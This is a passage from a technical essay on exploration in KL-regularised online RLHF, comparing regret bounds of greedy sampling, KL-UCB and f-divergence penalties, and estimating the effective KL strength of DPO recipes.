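| Penalty | Regret of KL-UCB, at most | Regret of any algorithm on its hardest problem, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger, $\eta\le\sqrt{T/K}$ | $\eta K\log^2T$ | $\eta K\log\big(T/(\eta^2K)\big)$ |
| Weaker, $\eta\ge\sqrt{T/K}$ | $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ | $\sqrt{KT}/\log K$ |

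The table omits constants and some logarithms. For the first lower bound, the reference policy is uniform, and half the actions have rewards slightly above or below 1/2. After $t$ rounds, a learner has tried a typical action about $t/K$ times, so it can't reliably detect a difference of $\sqrt{K/t}$.

A strong penalty keeps the probability of every action near $1/K$, so getting one action's sign wrong adds only about $\eta/K$ times the squared difference, or $\eta/t$, to the regret. The learner gets a fixed fraction of the signs wrong, which adds about $\eta K/t$ in round $t$ and about $\eta K\log T$ over $T$ rounds. With a weak penalty, a single mistake can add the full difference to the regret, as in an ordinary bandit, and the total grows like $\sqrt{KT}$.

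These limits apply with or without an exploration bonus. Under a strong penalty, exploration methods can remove the exponential factor from the greedy algorithm's regret bound, but none can improve on order $\eta K\log T$ across all problems. Under a weak penalty, no algorithm can guarantee logarithmic regret.

Ji and colleagues tested the change in growth in simulations with four actions and a million rounds, where the boundary is $\eta=500$. KL-UCB's worst regret across the problems grew like $\sqrt T$ without a penalty. With a penalty, its growth slowed over time, especially at smaller $\eta$. If the nine context–action pairs in the simulation by Wang and colleagues count as nine actions, the boundary there is about 24, so six of the ten values of $\eta$ are in the range where the penalty hardly matters.

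In a run with 60,000 prompts, as in *RLHF Workflow*, and $\eta=10$, the logarithmic regime would require fewer than roughly 600 unrelated actions. A language model has vastly more possible responses, but they share structure, so it is better to compare 600 with the number of separate things to learn about the reward, which nobody knows for a real reward model.

A policy can also have low KL-regularised regret but high ordinary regret, which counts only the lost reward. Ji and colleagues warn about this, and the three-response example shows how large the difference can be. At $\eta=1$, the optimal regularised policy produces the best response only 2 per cent of the time and earns an average reward of 0.25. Over a million rounds, it has zero KL-regularised regret and an ordinary regret of about 750,000. At $\eta=10$, the optimal policy earns 0.95. A strong penalty makes exploration easier partly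 because the learner only has to match a policy with much lower reward.

### Penalties other than KL

The greedy proofs rely on two effects of the KL penalty. Its curvature makes the shortfall proportional to a squared error, and the exponential form of the Gibbs policy prevents any response from becoming too rare. Other penalties can have one of these effects without the other.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* shows that many penalties can do the first. It gives each response a feature vector of $d$ numbers and models the chance of winning as

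$$P(a^1\succ a^2\mid x)=\mu\big(\phi(x,a^1)^\top\Theta\,\phi(x,a^2)\big),$$

where $\mu$ could be the logistic function. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the expression inside $\mu$, and the model allows cyclic preferences. The result applies to any strongly convex penalty, meaning one whose curvature never falls below a fixed positive level.

The proof compares the learner's policy with the opponent's best response. If the two policies were identical, the main part of the estimation error would cancel. Strong convexity ensures that they are close whenever the learner's shortfall $X$ is small. Leaving out constants, this gives

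$$X\le\sqrt{\eta X E}+E,$$

where $E$ is the average squared estimation error. Because $X$ appears on both sides, solving the inequality gives a shortfall of order $(1+\eta)E$. No step uses the Gibbs formula.

Exploration comes from the coverage policy that supplies the second response. If features sampled from that policy have average squared size at least $C_{\min}$ in every direction, the full regret bound is of order $\eta d^4(\log T)^2/C_{\min}$. Since feature vectors have length at most 1, $C_{\min}$ can't exceed $1/d$, so the bound is at least of order $\eta d^5(\log T)^2$. With 100 features, $d^5$ is 10 billion. The paper suggests that responses from several models, or at several temperatures, could provide the coverage. This is plausible for ordinary variation in wording, but it would still miss responses that all the models rarely generate.

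The second job depends on the choice of penalty. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* considers penalties of the form $\frac1\eta\mathbb E_{\pi_0}f(\pi/\pi_0)$, for which the optimal policy is

$$\pi_R(a\mid x)=\pi_0(a\mid x)\,h\big(\eta(R(x,a)-\lambda(x))\big),\qquad h=(f')^{-1}.$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The usual KL penalty makes $h$ an exponential. The forward KL divergence, which swaps the two policies, gives

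$$\frac{\pi_R(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}=\frac{1}{\eta\,(\lambda(x)-R(x,a))}\;\ge\;\frac1{\eta+1}$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. At $\eta=10$, a response keeps at least one eleventh of its reference probability, compared with 1/22,000 under the usual penalty. In the three-response example at $\eta=20$, greedy sampling with a forward KL penalty would draw the neglected response about once in 1,000 rounds instead of once in 200,000. At the other extreme, a pure $\chi^2$ penalty can reduce a response's probability to zero. The theorems in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* exclude that penalty.

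The first of the two algorithms the paper analyses adds an uncertainty bonus and has regret of order $\eta\,C_f\,d\log(NT/\delta)$, where $C_f$ depends on the penalty. This constant is 1 for the usual KL penalty and below 1 when a $\chi^2$ term is added. For forward KL, it is at least 1 and equals the largest ratio of any candidate's optimal policy to $\pi_0$, which can approach 100 in the three-response example. A penalty that improves greedy sampling can therefore worsen this regret bound.

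The second algorithm has no bonus and samples in proportion to $\pi_0h'$, which is larger for responses whose probabilities are more sensitive to reward errors. This derivative, which the paper calls a form of uncertainty, doesn't measure how much evidence the learner has. Under the usual KL penalty, the exponential is its own derivative, so this sampler is the greedy policy. In at least half of the rounds, the algorithm instead compares a draw from the Gibbs policy at $\eta+1$ with one from the policy at $\eta-1$. At $\eta=10$, the policy at $\eta-1$ draws the neglected response once in 1,400 rounds instead of once in 2,000, which is hardly more exploration. The algorithm's $1/T$ guarantee applies in the limit of many comparisons, when the estimate is already close to the truth, so it doesn't cover the early rounds in which a learner could get stuck.

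In simulations with ten actions and rewards linear in 25 features, the derivative-based algorithm did best and greedy sampling was competitive. Adding a $\chi^2$ or forward KL term to the usual penalty gave smaller shortfalls than the usual penalty alone. However, adding a term strengthens the penalty at the same $\eta$, and each policy is judged by its own objective, so lowering $\eta$ might have had much the same effect.

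### When only the top-ranked response counts

KL-regularised regret measures how well the learner reproduces a whole distribution. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, instead asks whether the fitted reward ranks the right response first. Temperature-zero regret is the loss from always giving that response:

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_aR^*(x,a)-R^*\big(x,\arg\max_a\hat R(x,a)\big)\Big].$$

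The learner still collects comparisons greedily at a fixed $\eta$, sampling both responses from the current policy. Under the paper's conditions, the expected total regret stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts. For offline comparisons drawn from $\pi_0$, the expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

The main condition is that, in every candidate reward function, the best response leads all the others by at least a fixed margin. A candidate then either ranks the right response first or causes at least a fixed loss. Any candidate that ranks the wrong response first fits the comparisons worse on average. The chance that such a candidate still has the best fit shrinks exponentially as data arrive, so these chances add up to a finite total.

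The margin condition is very strong, because two reward functions that differ by less than half the margin everywhere must have the same top response. A gradual change from one candidate to another therefore never changes the top response. For neural networks whose parameters vary continuously over a connected range, the condition can hold only if all candidates already agree on the best response to every prompt, in which case there is nothing to learn. The theorem is useful for finite or otherwise separated sets of candidates. Kang acknowledges that the linear class used in the simulation violates the condition, because it includes a reward function that scores all actions equally.

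The online bound also depends heavily on $\eta$. For pairs, the number of rounds it allows for learning contains the factor $e^{8\eta B}$, where $B$ is the largest absolute reward after centring. With $B=1$, the factor is about 3,000 at $\eta=1$ and $5.5\times10^{34}$ at $\eta=10$. The offline bound has no such factor because offline responses all come from $\pi_0$. Like the original greedy theorem, this guarantee gives no reason to prefer online sampling.

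Kang's simulation used the six-action set-up of Wu and colleagues, with a problem chosen so that the best action always led by at least 0.27. At $\eta=1$, 2 and 3, regret per round was close to zero before round 100. These conditions are easy for greedy sampling because the penalty keeps all six actions in use.

Temperature-zero regret can detect mistakes that barely change $J$ under a strong penalty. In the three-response example at $\eta=1$, getting the best response's reward completely wrong lowers $J$ by only 0.006 per round. With the same error, a system that always gives the top-ranked response would choose the second response and lose 0.5.

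The criterion also separates the penalty used to collect data from the one used in the final system. At $\eta=1$, greedy sampling draws the neglected response about once in 126 rounds, even though the final system may apply no penalty. A developer could do something similar by collecting comparisons at a small $\eta$ and computing the final policy at a larger one. This would add exploration without needing an estimate of uncertainty, but annotators would have to judge more mediocre responses, and the final policy would depend on reward estimates for responses that are still fairly rare in the data.

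### When no candidate reward is correct

The greedy guarantees assume that the true reward function is among the candidates. Real reward models only approximate it, a problem known as misspecification. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper on this by Hong, Wang and colleagues, *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*.

A small approximation error need not cause a large shortfall. If an estimate is within $\zeta$ of the true reward for every response, the shortfall is at most $\eta\zeta^2/2$ per round, or 0.0125 at $\eta=10$ and $\zeta=0.05$. But the learner picks the candidate estimate with the lowest average error on the responses it has collected, which may not be the one that is accurate for every response.

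Suppose a learner with numerical ratings has two candidate reward functions for the three-response prompt. The first overestimates the common response's reward by 0.05 and is otherwise right. The second is right about the two more common responses but gives the best response a reward of 0 instead of 1. If the learner currently follows the second candidate, the two candidates have these average squared errors on the data it collects:

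| Responses come from | Nearly right candidate | Badly wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy, $\eta=1$ | 0.0022 | 0.0080 |
| Greedy policy, $\eta=10$ | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| Half greedy at $\eta=10$, half $\pi_0$ | 0.0015 | 0.0052 |

At $\eta=1$ the learner soon switches to the nearly right candidate. At $\eta=10$ the best response appears so rarely that the badly wrong candidate has the lower error, and more data only reinforce that choice. The learner then typically loses 0.25 per round indefinitely, so its regret grows linearly in $T$. Taking half the responses from $\pi_0$ solves the problem in this case. A bonus would probably help too, by making the learner try the best response early, but the usual confidence widths are also derived by assuming that one candidate is exactly right.

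### The effective $\eta$ of language-model training

The greedy theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1, so if the rewards for a prompt span a range $B$, the value to compare with the theory is $\eta B$ rather than $\eta$. In DPO, the difference between two responses' rewards is the log-odds that the first beats the second, so a range of 1 means the best response beats the worst 73 per cent of the time, and a range of 3 means 95 per cent.

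The reward ranges in the next table are assumptions. Ziegler and colleagues scaled rewards to a standard deviation of 1, so the range for their runs is 4, or two standard deviations either side of the mean. That covers about 95 per cent of responses if the rewards are roughly normal.

| Training set-up | Published $\eta$ | Assumed range | Effective $\eta$ | Smallest guaranteed share of reference probability |
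|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO recipes of Guo, Dong, Xie and their colleagues | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| The same recipes | 10 | 3 | 30 | 1 in $10^{13}$ |
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | 10 | 4 | 40 | 1 in $2\times10^{17}$ |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 33 | 4 | 130 | 1 in $10^{57}$ |

Measured probability ratios provide a check without any assumption about rewards. In the Anthropic run that Dong and colleagues cite, the average ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the reference policy's exceeded $e^{25}$. If the new policy was close to a Gibbs policy, its effective $\eta$ was above 25.

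All these values are well above 5.6, the largest $\eta$ at which the greedy bound can be smaller than KL-UCB's after a million rounds. With a reward range of 3, $\eta$ would have to be below 1.9, which means a KL penalty more than five times as strong as in the usual DPO recipes. The theory doesn't cover recipes with no KL penalty. The exponential bounds therefore don't explain why online DPO works without a bonus.

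But a large effective $\eta$ doesn't show that online DPO misses good responses. The reward range includes nonsense that nobody needs to find, and how rarely $\pi_0$ writes the good responses matters more. If it writes them once in 100 attempts, $\rho$ may be around 100 even at an effective $\eta$ of 30. Comparisons on other prompts may also correct the estimate before the model produces the missing response. On the other hand, gradient training can make a response rarer than the Gibbs formula allows, and replacing the reference policy after each round weakens the penalty further.

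A direct test would train a language model with and without an exploration bonus at several values of $\eta$, keeping the sampling rule, labels and number of updates the same. It would also need prompts for which $\pi_0$ rarely produces a good response but an annotator or program can recognise one. On easier prompts, ordinary sampling would find good responses at any of these values of $\eta$, so the two methods could perform equally well even if the theory is right about harder prompts.
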